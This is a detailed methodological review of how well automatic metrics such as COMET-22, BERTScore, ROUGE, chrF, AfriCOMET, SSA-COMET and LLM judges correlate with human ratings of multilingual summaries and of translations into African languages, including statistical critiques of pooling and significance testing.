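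Agreement between raters was moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging about 0.45 for both qualities. For coherence, it ranged from 0.32 in Turkish and Arabic to 0.71 in Hebrew. The Japanese figure of 0.61 is hard to interpret, because alpha measures agreement between raters and Japanese had only one.

### COMET without the article

Mondshine and colleagues adapted COMET by "excluding the source input" to compare the summary with the reference only. They believed they were the first to propose COMET for a task other than translation, although others had tried it on English summaries in 2022.

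The paper does not explain how it excluded the source. This matters because two of the six parts of COMET's combined vector depend on the source. *SteerEval* (Casola, Shim and colleagues, 2026) followed the same design and describes it as replacing the source with an empty string, so the 2025 study probably did the same.

An empty string does not switch the source off. The encoder adds a start marker and an end marker to every text, so an empty text still gets a vector, and this vector is the same for every summary. The regressor then compares each output with a fixed point. In the two-number example used earlier, the reference was *r* = (0.6, 0.4), and a simple rule started from 1 and subtracted half of each difference. Suppose that the empty text has the vector *s* = (0.9, 0.1). Two outputs, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), are equally far from the reference, but the first lies near *s* and the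 second does not:

| Output | Sum of \|*h* − *r*\| | Sum of \|*h* − *s*\| | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The difference of 0.4 is unrelated to the article or the reference. The real regressor is more complicated, and the empty text may affect its scores much less. But COMET-22's training data had no examples with an empty source, and the study did not measure the effect.

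### Pooled results and the researchers' explanation

The main comparison by resource level pools all summaries from four languages and computes one Pearson correlation for each metric:

| Metric | Low-resource, coherence | Low-resource, completeness | High-resource, coherence | High-resource, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore (one-language BERT) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
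| BERTScore (multilingual BERT) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| MoverScore | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

COMET has the highest correlation in three of the four columns. In the low-resource languages it leads the best BERTScore by 0.02 for coherence and 0.03 for completeness. In the high-resource languages it has its largest lead, 0.05, for coherence, but falls behind both versions of BERTScore for completeness. All the correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.32 means that the metric accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

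Mondshine and colleagues think that being trained for evaluation helps COMET judge text as people do, especially in low-resource languages. They hypothesise that a metric trained on summaries would do even better, but they did not train or test one, so they are extrapolating from a translation metric. They still recommend in their conclusion that neural models trained for multilingual summarisation replace n-gram metrics.

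The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training on ratings, because COMET-22 uses the large XLM-R encoder, while the BERTScore versions use multilingual BERT or a BERT model for one language. A BERTScore computed with XLM-R large would have separated the effect of training from that of the encoder. Rei and colleagues made such a comparison for translation in 2020, using the same base encoder in both metrics, but the study of summaries does not include one.

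The LLM judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did poorly, but this is weak evidence about current LLM judges. The model dates from 2023, and it had also written half of the summaries it judged. Casola and colleagues add that a judge without a reference has less information than COMET, which always has one.

### How much a lead of 0.02 is worth

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how precise it is. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts *r* to a quantity *z* whose error is nearly normal:

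$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The paper does not give the number of summaries behind each pooled figure. The researchers aimed for at least 400 per language, or 1,600 for the four low-resource languages. With *r* = 0.18 and *n* = 1,600, Fisher's *z* is 0.182 with a standard error of 0.025, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.13 to 0.23 for the correlation. If all 3,200 low-resource summaries were used, the interval would be 0.15 to 0.21. Both intervals include BERTScore's correlation of 0.16.

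Overlap with an interval does not settle the comparison, because both metrics scored the same summaries and were checked against the same ratings. If the sample happens to contain some careless ratings, both correlations fall together, and their difference is more stable than either one alone. A paired test takes this into account. When both correlations are small, the standard error of their difference is roughly

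$$SE_{\text{diff}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two metrics' scores. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard error for 1,600 summaries is 0.025, so a lead of 0.02 is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The lead would reach significance only if the two metrics agreed with each other almost perfectly, with $\rho$ above about 0.92. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02 at $\rho$ = 0.5, a study would need about 20,000 summaries. The lead of 0.03 for completeness is 1.2 standard errors under the same assumptions.

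Mondshine and colleagues did not run a paired test. Their power analysis, which led to the target of 400 samples, and the significance marks in their tables both concern whether a correlation differs from zero. Some of the marks must be wrong. In the results by language type, a correlation of −0.01 for ROUGE-3 is marked *p* < 0.01, which would take more than 66,000 summaries. The Hebrew correlation of 0.38 for COMET has no mark, although it would be highly significant with even 100 summaries. They have released their ratings and code, so a paired test is possible.

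### Language by language

An appendix gives the correlations for each language. The table shows Pearson's *r* for the four low-resource languages, with coherence before the slash and completeness after it. It includes the best metric for each language on both coherence and completeness.

| Metric | Yoruba | Turkish | Hebrew | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 / 0.11 | **0.45** / 0.12 | −0.14 / −0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
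| ROUGE-L | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.09 | −0.26 / −0.21 | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L on multilingual BERT's word pieces | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.28 / 0.05 | **0.46** / **0.49** | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| BERTScore, version not stated | **0.16** / **0.25** | 0.07 / 0.12 | −0.01 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.13 |
| BERTScore (multilingual BERT) | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.23 / 0.09 | −0.15 / −0.07 | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| BERTScore (one-language BERT) | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.15 |
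| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.01 / 0.16 | 0.08 / **0.16** | −0.10 / 0.00 | **0.16** / 0.10 |
| COMET-22 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.11 / **0.25** |

COMET is the best metric in one of the eight cells, completeness in Ukrainian. It has a higher correlation than ordinary ROUGE-L in four cells and the same correlation in one. ROUGE-L computed on word pieces has a higher correlation than COMET in six. The claim that COMET outperforms n-gram metrics in low-resource languages therefore does not hold for most of these cells. The pooled table by resource level could not show this because it contains no n-gram metrics.

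In Yoruba, COMET's scores are almost unrelated to the ratings (0.01 and 0.06). Mondshine and colleagues suspect that the Yoruba summaries were poor and that this weakened all the metrics, although the raters gave them fairly high scores. Another likely cause is that XLM-R, COMET's encoder, was not pretrained on Yoruba. BERTScore with multilingual BERT, which was pretrained on Yoruba, reaches 0.09 and 0.15. The study had no BERT model trained for Yoruba alone, so it is hard to say how much more a better-suited encoder would help. Its list of "language-specific" models names multilingual BERT for both Yoruba and Ukrainian, so the two BERTScore rows should agree for those languages. They differ, and the paper does not explain why.

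The Turkish results are the clearest evidence against COMET. All nine n-gram variants in the appendix have a higher correlation for coherence than COMET's 0.21, and the best, ROUGE-2, reaches 0.45. COMET-22's training data included 5,171 ratings of translations into Turkish, 90,805 into Chinese and none into Hebrew, yet COMET's correlation for coherence is 0.08 in Chinese and 0.38 in Hebrew. In these languages, training on ratings of translations into a language did not reliably help COMET score summaries in it.

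COMET's good average depends on Hebrew. Across the four low-resource languages, its mean correlation for coherence is 0.18, compared with 0.06 for BERTScore using multilingual BERT and 0.11 for BERTScore using single-language models. Without Hebrew, COMET's mean falls to 0.11, while ordinary ROUGE-L has 0.18.

#### Spearman's rho tells a somewhat different story

The appendix also gives Spearman correlations, on which COMET is the best metric in three of the eight cells: coherence in Hebrew (0.38), completeness in Hebrew (0.49) and completeness in Ukrainian (0.25). It also has the highest average of any metric over the four languages, 0.19 for coherence and 0.22 for completeness. In Yoruba it remains near zero (0.00 and 0.02).

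The two tables differ most for completeness in Hebrew, where Spearman's rho is 0.49 and Pearson's *r* is 0.17. This could happen if the metric orders the summaries well but its scores do not rise linearly with the ratings. One table may also contain a mistake. The Hebrew columns for coherence look like copies, because eleven of the twelve metrics that appear in both tables have the same Hebrew value, while the two coefficients differ for nearly every metric in the other languages. COMET's 0.38 is one of the repeated values, so it is unclear which coefficient it represents. Without Hebrew, COMET's Spearman average for coherence is 0.13, slightly below BERTScore with monolingual models (0.14) and ROUGE-1 (0.16).

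### What pooling does to a correlation

A pooled correlation combines how well a metric orders the summaries within each language with whether languages with higher average ratings also have higher average metric scores. The second depends on how strict the raters were in each country and on how the metric handles each script and spelling system, and has little to do with whether the metric distinguishes good summaries from bad ones.

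A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a metric scores three summaries in each of two languages:

| Language | Human ratings | Metric scores | Correlation within the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 1.00 |

The metric ranks the summaries in the same order as the raters in both languages. However, raters were stricter in language A, where the metric gives higher scores, so Pearson's *r* is −0.58 when all six summaries are pooled.

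Something similar seems to have happened to chrF in the high-fusional languages. Its pooled correlation with coherence is −0.46, which is lower than the correlation in either language alone (0.09 for Arabic and −0.21 for Hebrew, according to the appendix). The average coherence rating was 2.6 in Arabic and 3.8 in Hebrew, so a higher average chrF in Arabic than in Hebrew would be enough to lower the pooled correlation.

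Mondshine and colleagues also report an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1 for the Hebrew ratings, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4. With that average, the standard deviation can be at most √(0.2 × 2.8), or 0.75. Either the figures contain an error or the Hebrew raters used a longer scale. A longer scale would make the pooled correlations in the groups that include Hebrew still harder to interpret.

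Pooling also changes the results for COMET. In the high-resource languages its pooled correlation for completeness is 0.13, which is lower than in any of the four languages (0.24 in Chinese, 0.18 in Japanese, 0.23 in Arabic and 0.14 in Spanish). For coherence the pooled figure is 0.32, as high as in the best language, Spanish, although the other three have 0.21 or less. Averaging the separate languages gives a different picture:

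| COMET-22, Pearson's *r* | High-resource, pooled | High-resource, average of languages | Low-resource, pooled | Low-resource, average of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Completeness | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

COMET's correlation with human ratings of completeness is much higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones when languages are pooled, but lower when each language's correlation is computed separately and then averaged. The pooled result was the main evidence for the view that training for evaluation helps most where resources are low, and the results for single languages contradict that view. Researchers can avoid this effect of pooling by averaging the correlations of separate languages, or by subtracting each language's mean from the ratings and metric scores before pooling.

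### Tokenisers, lemmas and the case of Hebrew

The study's findings on n-gram metrics concern how text is split into words. Hebrew attaches short words such as "the", "in" and "to" to the start of the next word, so *habayit* ("the house"), *babayit* ("in the house") and *labayit* ("to the house") are each written as one word. If the reference is *hakelev nikhnas labayit* ("the dog went into the house") and the output is *hakelev babayit* ("the dog is in the house"), a metric that splits text at spaces finds one shared word, *hakelev*. ROUGE-L then has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F-score of 0.4. A lemmatiser reduces both versions of "house" to *bayit*, which adds a second match and raises the F-score to 0.8.

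A tokeniser that splits words into pieces can have a similar effect without a dictionary if it separates the prefix from the noun, but it cannot solve the whole problem. Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* that common tokenisers treat a text as a series of meaningful units laid end to end, which is not true of Hebrew and Arabic. Both languages build many words by fitting a root of consonants into a pattern. *Katav* ("he wrote") and *kotev* ("writes") share the root *k-t-v*, but Hebrew spelling puts an extra letter inside the second word, so no way of splitting it gives the root as a single piece.

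Mondshine and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on whole words, on multilingual BERT's word pieces, on units from a tokeniser made for the language, and on lemmas. The table gives Pearson's *r* for coherence and completeness:

| What ROUGE-L counts | Hebrew | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words split at spaces | −0.26 / −0.21 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.09 |
| Multilingual BERT's word pieces | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.05 |
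| Units from a tokeniser for the language | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.08 |
| Lemmas | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.10 |

In Hebrew, each of these changes turns a negative correlation into a clearly positive one. On completeness, the adapted ROUGE-L has a much higher Pearson correlation (0.46 to 0.49) than COMET (0.17). The results are closer on coherence, where COMET's 0.38 falls between ROUGE-L's scores with the language-specific tokeniser and with lemmas. Correlations rise only slightly in Arabic and fall slightly on coherence in Turkish, where the researchers suspect that tokenisers split long words in the wrong places.

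They conclude that n-gram metrics fail in high-fusional languages because of their rich morphology, and report a pooled ROUGE-1 correlation of −0.25 for coherence in that group. But the negative correlations come only from Hebrew. Arabic has the same kind of morphology, yet every n-gram metric there correlates positively with both qualities, with Pearson correlations between 0.06 and 0.17.

Morphology also cannot explain why the Hebrew correlations are negative. Missed matches add noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero. ROUGE-1's correlation of −0.31 in Hebrew means that summaries sharing more words with the reference tended to receive worse ratings. chrF would find the letters of *bayit* in all three forms of "house", yet its Hebrew correlation for coherence is also negative, at −0.21. Something else in the Hebrew data or the scoring must be the cause. Mondshine and colleagues mention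 that some ROUGE programs discard characters outside the Latin alphabet, which would leave little Hebrew text to compare, but this would not affect chrF. They also cite earlier work that found negative ROUGE correlations in Hebrew.

The success of lemmas for coherence is also puzzling because the researchers had damaged coherence partly by replacing words with their lemmas. A metric that first lemmatises both texts cannot detect this damage, because the damaged and undamaged words become the same. Its correlation of 0.42 with coherence in Hebrew must come from something else, such as missing content or sentences in the wrong order. The two ratings may also have moved together. In every language, raters preferred the same model's summaries for both qualities, and the researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score.

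### Which languages count as low-resource

Only Spanish and Japanese meet the threshold for high-resource languages, 0.1 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens. Chinese falls just short at 0.099 per cent and Arabic is far below at 0.031 per cent, but Mondshine and colleagues labelled both as high-resource. They say they chose Arabic because raters were available and because it has a larger share than Hebrew, its partner in the high-fusional pair. Turkish has almost twice Arabic's share but counts as low-resource because its partner is Japanese.

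Applying the threshold strictly would leave two languages in the high-resource group, one of them with only 188 ratings, and six in the low-resource group. COMET's average Pearson correlation would then be 0.15 for coherence and 0.17 for completeness in the low-resource group, against 0.27 and 0.16 in the high-resource group. The apparent effect of resource level therefore depends on how two of the languages are classified.

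GPT-3's training data is also a poor guide to which languages COMET can handle, because neither COMET nor the embedding metrics use GPT-3 as an encoder. COMET's encoder, XLM-R, was pretrained on Turkish, Hebrew and Ukrainian but not Yoruba, and the low-resource group includes all four. The group averages obscure this difference, which may matter more for COMET than whether a language is labelled high-resource or low-resource.

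### Stated limits and a follow-up on other summaries

Mondshine and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their raters scored only two qualities, whereas a common scheme for summaries has four: fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance. In earlier trials with all four, agreement between raters was close to zero, apparently because they could not tell the qualities apart. The number of ratings also varied with the supply of workers, and Japanese had far fewer than the other languages.

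Casola and colleagues tested COMET-22 on a different set of summaries, the test set of SEAHORSE, where trained raters had answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary. They left the source empty and, because COMET needs a reference, kept only the machine-written summaries that had one. The average Pearson correlation over the six questions was 0.38 for Turkish, 0.36 for Russian, 0.29 for Vietnamese, 0.27 for Spanish and 0.25 for German. The Turkish average is well above the 0.21 and 0.09 in the eight-language study, even though no one had deliberately damaged the SEAHORSE summaries. Those summaries come from several systems of very different quality, which gives a metric more real variation to detect. The trained raters may also have made fewer mistakes.

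COMET's performance depended heavily on which quality of a summary was being judged. In Turkish, its scores correlated at 0.65 with whether a summary was comprehensible and 0.38 with whether it captured the main ideas, but only 0.20 with whether the article supported everything in it. The correlation with that last quality was 0.22 or less in all five languages. COMET was not given the article, so it could detect an invented claim only if the claim made the summary differ from the reference.

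## COMET on translations into African languages (2024 to 2025)

COMET-22's near-zero correlations for Yoruba summaries may be due to its encoder, XLM-R, whose pretraining text includes no Yoruba. The effect of the language is easier to see in translations into African languages, because COMET-22 was trained to score translations, not summaries. Two teams with some members in common have built versions of COMET for these languages, AfriCOMET in 2024 and SSA-COMET in 2025, and each collected new human ratings to test its metric.

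### AfriCOMET: a new encoder with the old ratings

Before 2024 there were hardly any ratings of translations into sub-Saharan languages to test a metric against. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* introduced AfriMTE, a set of ratings covering 13 language pairs: English into nine sub-Saharan languages and Egyptian Arabic, Yoruba into English, Moroccan Arabic into French, and English into French as a control. The sentences come from Wikipedia, and the open model NLLB-200 translated them for most pairs. For Swahili and French the researchers used an older model, M2M-100, because NLLB-200 made almost no errors there for raters to find.

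At least two native speakers marked the errors in each translation and then gave a DA rating for how well it kept the meaning of the source. The researchers discarded translations whose ratings differed by more than 34 points. Only 240 of the 520 Igbo translations remained, and the final test sets had 120 to 250 translations per language pair.

AfriCOMET was trained on the same million DA ratings as COMET-22, none of which involve an African language, but it uses a different encoder. This encoder, AfroXLM-R, is XLM-R large after further pretraining on text in 17 African languages. To isolate its effect, the researchers trained the same metric once with XLM-R large and once with AfroXLM-R. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings for translations from English.

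| Output language | In XLM-R's pretraining text | In AfroXLM-R's | Metric with XLM-R | Metric with AfroXLM-R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | yes | yes | 0.401 | 0.515 | +0.114 |
| Somali | yes | yes | 0.466 | 0.554 | +0.088 |
| Swahili | yes | yes | 0.739 | 0.688 | −0.051 |
| Xhosa | yes | yes | 0.070 | 0.191 | +0.121 |
| Igbo | no | yes | 0.413 | 0.592 | +0.179 |
| Yoruba | no | yes | 0.193 | 0.287 | +0.094 |
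| Kikuyu | no | no | 0.281 | 0.389 | +0.108 |
| Luo | no | no | 0.201 | 0.283 | +0.082 |
| Twi | no | no | 0.103 | 0.157 | +0.054 |

The correlation rose in eight of the nine languages. The average gain was 0.14 for the two languages that the new encoder added (Igbo and Yoruba), 0.07 for the four that XLM-R already covered, and 0.08 for the three that neither encoder covered. With so few translations, each correlation has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.09, so the change in any one language is weak evidence. Kikuyu may have gained from text in related languages, since Swahili and Xhosa are also Bantu. Luo's gain was almost as large and is harder to explain, because Luo belongs to a different family from all the others.

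The researchers also tried a second design, which they call multi-task training. The original, single-task COMET predicts one score from the three texts. The multi-task version takes the texts in three combinations (source and output, output and reference, all three), learns to predict the rating from each, and averages the three scores. All three tasks are translation evaluation, so "multi-task" does not imply any training on summaries.

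The Spearman correlation, averaged over the 13 pairs and four extra Yoruba test sets, was 0.24 for BLEU, 0.28 for chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts shared words and word pairs), 0.33 for COMET-22 and 0.38 for GPT-4 as a judge. It was 0.41 for the single-task AfriCOMET and 0.44 for the multi-task version.

Adding African ratings to the training data did not help at this stage. WMT had collected 30,021 of them in 2022, for 46 language pairs, but they covered only 99 source sentences, and each translation had only one rater. When the researchers added them to the million other ratings, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau fell, although Pearson's *r* rose. They suspected that the set was too small and had too few source sentences.

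### SSA-COMET and its 63,000 ratings

AfriMTE offered little training data and covered only one translation system per language pair. To fill both gaps, Li, Wang and colleagues (*SSA-COMET*, 2025) collected more than 63,000 ratings for 13 pairs. They took 1,500 sentences from 200 articles on Global Voices, a news site that volunteers translate into many languages. Nine pairs start from English and three from French. The thirteenth, from Portuguese into the Mozambican language Emakhuwa, draws on news from Voice of America and is used only for testing.

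Six systems translated the Global Voices sentences: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5, Google Translate, NLLB-200 and M2M-100. Three languages had only five systems, because Google Translate does not support Kikuyu and GPT-4o declined more than half of the requests for Ewe and Wolof.

To choose raters, Li and colleagues gave each candidate 22 translations to rate, two of them repeats. They looked for people who scored the repeats within 5 points of each other, marked an error whenever they gave a low score, and mostly scored within 20 points of their fellow rater. The best two candidates for each language split about 6,300 translations between them, and both rated 300 of these as a check.

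Agreement between the two raters on those 300 varied widely by language. The Spearman correlation was 0.78 for Kikuyu, 0.77 for Twi, 0.52 for Yoruba and 0.48 for Hausa, but 0.34 for Lingala, 0.25 for Igbo and 0.11 for Zulu. Li and colleagues used the last three only for training and kept them out of the test set. Agreement on Zulu may have been low because the systems translated well into it, leaving few differences in quality to rank, rather than because the raters were careless. For Igbo and Zulu, the researchers assumed that one rater was better and kept only the ratings of whichever one agreed more closely with an AfriCOMET model, so an older metric helped determine its successor's training data.

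The agreement figures also give a rough ceiling for any metric. If each rating is the true quality plus an independent error, and the two raters correlate at $r_{12}$, then a perfect metric would correlate with a single rater at

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{12}}$$

The Pearson correlation between raters was 0.406 for Hausa and 0.735 for Kikuyu, which limits a metric's correlation with their ratings to about 0.64 and 0.86. SSA-COMET's correlations, 0.514 and 0.764, are 81 and 89 per cent of those limits. Much of the gap between the two languages is therefore due to lower agreement between the Hausa raters.

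The figures for ChrF++ on this test set are probably somewhat too high because of one of the quality filters. To remove careless ratings, the researchers discarded translations with a human score in the top 20 per cent and a chrF score in the bottom 20 per cent, and the reverse. They seem to have done this before dividing the data, so the test set also lacks the translations on which chrF and the raters disagreed most. If both scores were normally distributed with a true correlation of 0.40, the filter would remove just under 3 per cent of the translations and raise the correlation to 0.46. Other metrics would gain less, depending on how closely they resemble chrF.

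### Results language by language

SSA-COMET uses a later version of AfroXLM-R, pretrained on 76 languages, and is trained on 50,333 of the new ratings and the million older ones. Its test set contains translations of articles absent from the training data. The table gives Spearman correlations. AfriCOMET 1.1 has the same encoder as SSA-COMET but was trained without African ratings. MetricX-24 is the 2024 version of Google's learned metric.

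| Translation | Output language in XLM-R's text | ChrF++ | COMET-22 | AfriCOMET 1.1, single-task | MetricX-24 | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | SSA-COMET, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Amharic | yes | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.588 | **0.659** | 0.605 | 0.629 |
| English to Hausa | yes | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.465 | 0.495 | 0.471 | **0.502** |
| English to Kikuyu | no | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.492 | 0.622 | 0.735 | **0.765** |
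| English to Kinyarwanda | no | 0.459 | 0.335 | 0.507 | **0.620** | 0.528 | 0.602 |
| English to Luo | no | 0.612 | 0.361 | 0.616 | 0.543 | **0.782** | 0.773 |
| English to Twi | no | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.527 | 0.637 | **0.710** | 0.700 |
| English to Yoruba | no | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.442 | 0.455 | 0.524 | **0.558** |
| French to Ewe | no | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.581 | 0.658 | **0.670** |
| French to Wolof | no | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.493 | 0.560 | **0.750** | 0.732 |
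| Portuguese to Emakhuwa | no | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.238 | 0.378 | **0.487** | 0.327 |
| Average | | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.625 | **0.626** |

COMET-22 has the lowest average in the table, below even BLEU's 0.374. It beats ChrF++ for only two of the ten languages, clearly for Amharic and by 0.003 for Hausa. It trails ChrF++ for the other eight, by 0.09 for Yoruba and by as much as 0.34 for Kikuyu.

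Amharic and Hausa are also the only two of the ten languages on XLM-R's published language list, which COMET-22's model card repeats. So on this test set, COMET-22 matches or beats ChrF++ for the two languages included in its encoder's pretraining text and does worse than ChrF++ for the other eight.

The same rule nearly holds in AfriMTE, which had no chrF filter. There, COMET-22 did worse than chrF++ for all five languages missing from XLM-R's training text (Igbo, Kikuyu, Luo, Twi and Yoruba). It did better for seven of the eight pairs whose output language XLM-R covers, including Yoruba into English. The exception is Xhosa, where the median human rating was a perfect 100, leaving little difference in quality for any metric to rank. The rule is weaker on four extra Yoruba test sets, where COMET-22 beat chrF++ on film subtitles, news and TED talks and trailed it by 0.01 on texts about information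 technology.

Languages with more text on the web are more likely to be in XLM-R's training data and also differ in other ways, so this sorting alone does not show that the encoder is the cause. Comparing COMET-22 with the single-task form of AfriCOMET 1.1 gives better evidence, because both were trained on the same ratings and differ mainly in their encoder. AfriCOMET's gains over COMET-22 were large only for the languages its encoder added. They averaged 0.18 across the seven languages from Kikuyu to Wolof, with a gain of 0.26 for Luo. The gains were 0.04 for Amharic and 0.06 for Hausa, which XLM-R already covered, and 0.04 for Emakhuwa, which neither encoder covers.

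Coverage does not fully explain the remaining weaknesses. AfriCOMET 1.1 in this form only matches ChrF++ on average, and its correlation for Hausa is still one of the lowest after the change of encoder. Low agreement between the Hausa raters probably accounts for part of that low correlation.

### What ratings in the same languages add

The models in the study share enough components that comparing them gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. All figures are average Spearman correlations over the ten test languages.

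| Metric | Encoder | Training ratings | Design | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | XLM-R | 1 million, none African | single-task | 0.342 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | AfroXLM-R, 76 languages | 1 million, none African | single-task | 0.481 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | AfroXLM-R, 76 languages | 1 million, none African | multi-task | 0.538 |
| SSA-COMET, African ratings only | AfroXLM-R, 76 languages | 50,000 African | multi-task | 0.586 |
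| SSA-COMET | AfroXLM-R, 76 languages | both | multi-task | 0.626 |

The encoder brings the largest single gain, 0.139. With that encoder, 50,000 ratings in the relevant languages did better than a million in other languages, and combining the two did best. Adding the million to the 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.586 to 0.626, with gains in all ten languages. In the single-task design, however, adding the million made almost no difference on average (0.577 without it, 0.573 with it) and lowered the correlation in seven languages, most of all in Ewe, from 0.658 to 0.599. Li and colleagues do not explain why the two designs gave such different results.

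They credit the gains in languages such as Twi and Wolof to high-quality training data in the language, but there is another possible explanation. The training and test ratings came from the same two raters in each language, who judged the same six systems on the same kind of news. A metric can learn the habits of those raters and the typical faults of those systems, which would raise its score on the test set without making it better at evaluating translations into the language.

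AfriMTE is a partly independent test of SSA-COMET. Its ratings come from a separate campaign and its texts from Wikipedia instead of the news, but both of its translation systems are also among the six behind SSA-COMET's data. Li and colleagues ran both multi-task metrics on it, and SSA-COMET's gain of 0.088 on its own test set almost disappeared. The average Spearman correlation was 0.505 for AfriCOMET 1.1 and 0.507 for SSA-COMET. For the six languages that are in SSA-COMET's training ratings and are also output languages in AfriMTE, the averages were 0.486 and 0.487. The correlation for Twi, one of the languages that had improved most on SSA-COMET's test set, fell from 0.209 to 0.194.

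Pearson's *r* did rise on AfriMTE, from 0.543 to 0.589. When the AfriCOMET team added the 2022 African ratings, Pearson's *r* also rose, but rank correlation did not. Extreme values weigh heavily in Pearson's *r*, so African ratings may mainly help a metric give very bad translations a low enough score. AfriMTE's test sets are small, so a modest gain in rank correlation could go undetected. Still, the results so far support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues make, namely that ratings in a language help a metric predict further ratings from the same campaign.

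### Emakhuwa

SSA-COMET did worst in Emakhuwa, with a correlation of 0.327, compared with 0.414 for ChrF++, 0.378 for MetricX-24, 0.463 for Claude 3.7 and 0.487 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rater disagreement does not explain this, since agreement (0.58) was about as high as in most of the other languages. Li and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the encoder, whose 76 languages do not include Emakhuwa. But Emakhuwa is also the only test language with no ratings in the training data, which may also have contributed.

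A later test helps to separate these causes. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used the same test data and added Portuguese to Nyanja, another pair with no training ratings. SSA-COMET's average correlation was 0.630 over the eleven pairs, compared with 0.626 over the original ten. If the results for the ten did not change, its correlation for Nyanja must be about 0.67. Part of that is because Nyanja was the easiest pair for the metrics in general. But SSA-COMET still worked on a language with no ratings, so the encoder is the more likely cause of its failure in Emakhuwa.

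ChrF++ is a reasonable choice when an encoder's training data included no text in the language, because counting shared characters requires no such training. It still depends on a good reference.

### Learned metrics against LLM judges

On SSA-COMET's test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro and SSA-COMET had almost the same average correlation, at 0.625 and 0.626. Each had the highest correlation in four of the ten languages, and MetricX-24 had the highest in the other two. Excluding Emakhuwa, SSA-COMET leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.019 on average. Without a reference translation, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads 0.603 to 0.579.

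Unlike an ordinary prompt, the LLM judges' prompt contained the raters' guidelines and five rated translations in the language, one from each fifth of the quality scale. Without these examples, the correlation fell from 0.583 to 0.470 for Claude 3.7 and from 0.513 to 0.325 for the larger of two Llama 4 models. Asking a judge to mark the errors before giving a score lowered the correlation for all eight models. The judges, like SSA-COMET, did well with ratings in the language, but they needed only five, while SSA-COMET had about 4,700 per language. SSA-COMET costs far less to run and scores the test set of a language pair in under two minutes.

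Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 had produced some of the translations, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 were partly judging output from their own model families. But newer models have since replaced all the judges in the study, so the comparison may understate what LLM judges can do now.

The WMT 2025 evaluation task covers a wider range of languages. Its 14 pairs with references include Estonian, Icelandic and Bhojpuri (a language of India and Nepal) as well as high-resource languages such as Japanese and Russian. The figures below, from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, are accuracies rather than correlations. At system level, a metric scores higher when it agrees with the raters on which of two systems is better. At segment level, it scores higher when it orders two translations of the same text as the raters did.

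| Metric | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge without reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding metric | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | n-gram metric | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | learned metric | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Learned metrics do not lead at either level. This surprised the organisers, who offer several partial explanations. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages. Some developers also use metrics like COMET to tune their translation systems, which teaches the systems to produce output that the metric scores highly. When the organisers removed the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely moved. The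 choice of texts may also have favoured chrF. To save effort, the human raters judged only the half of the texts on which the systems' outputs differed most, as measured by chrF.

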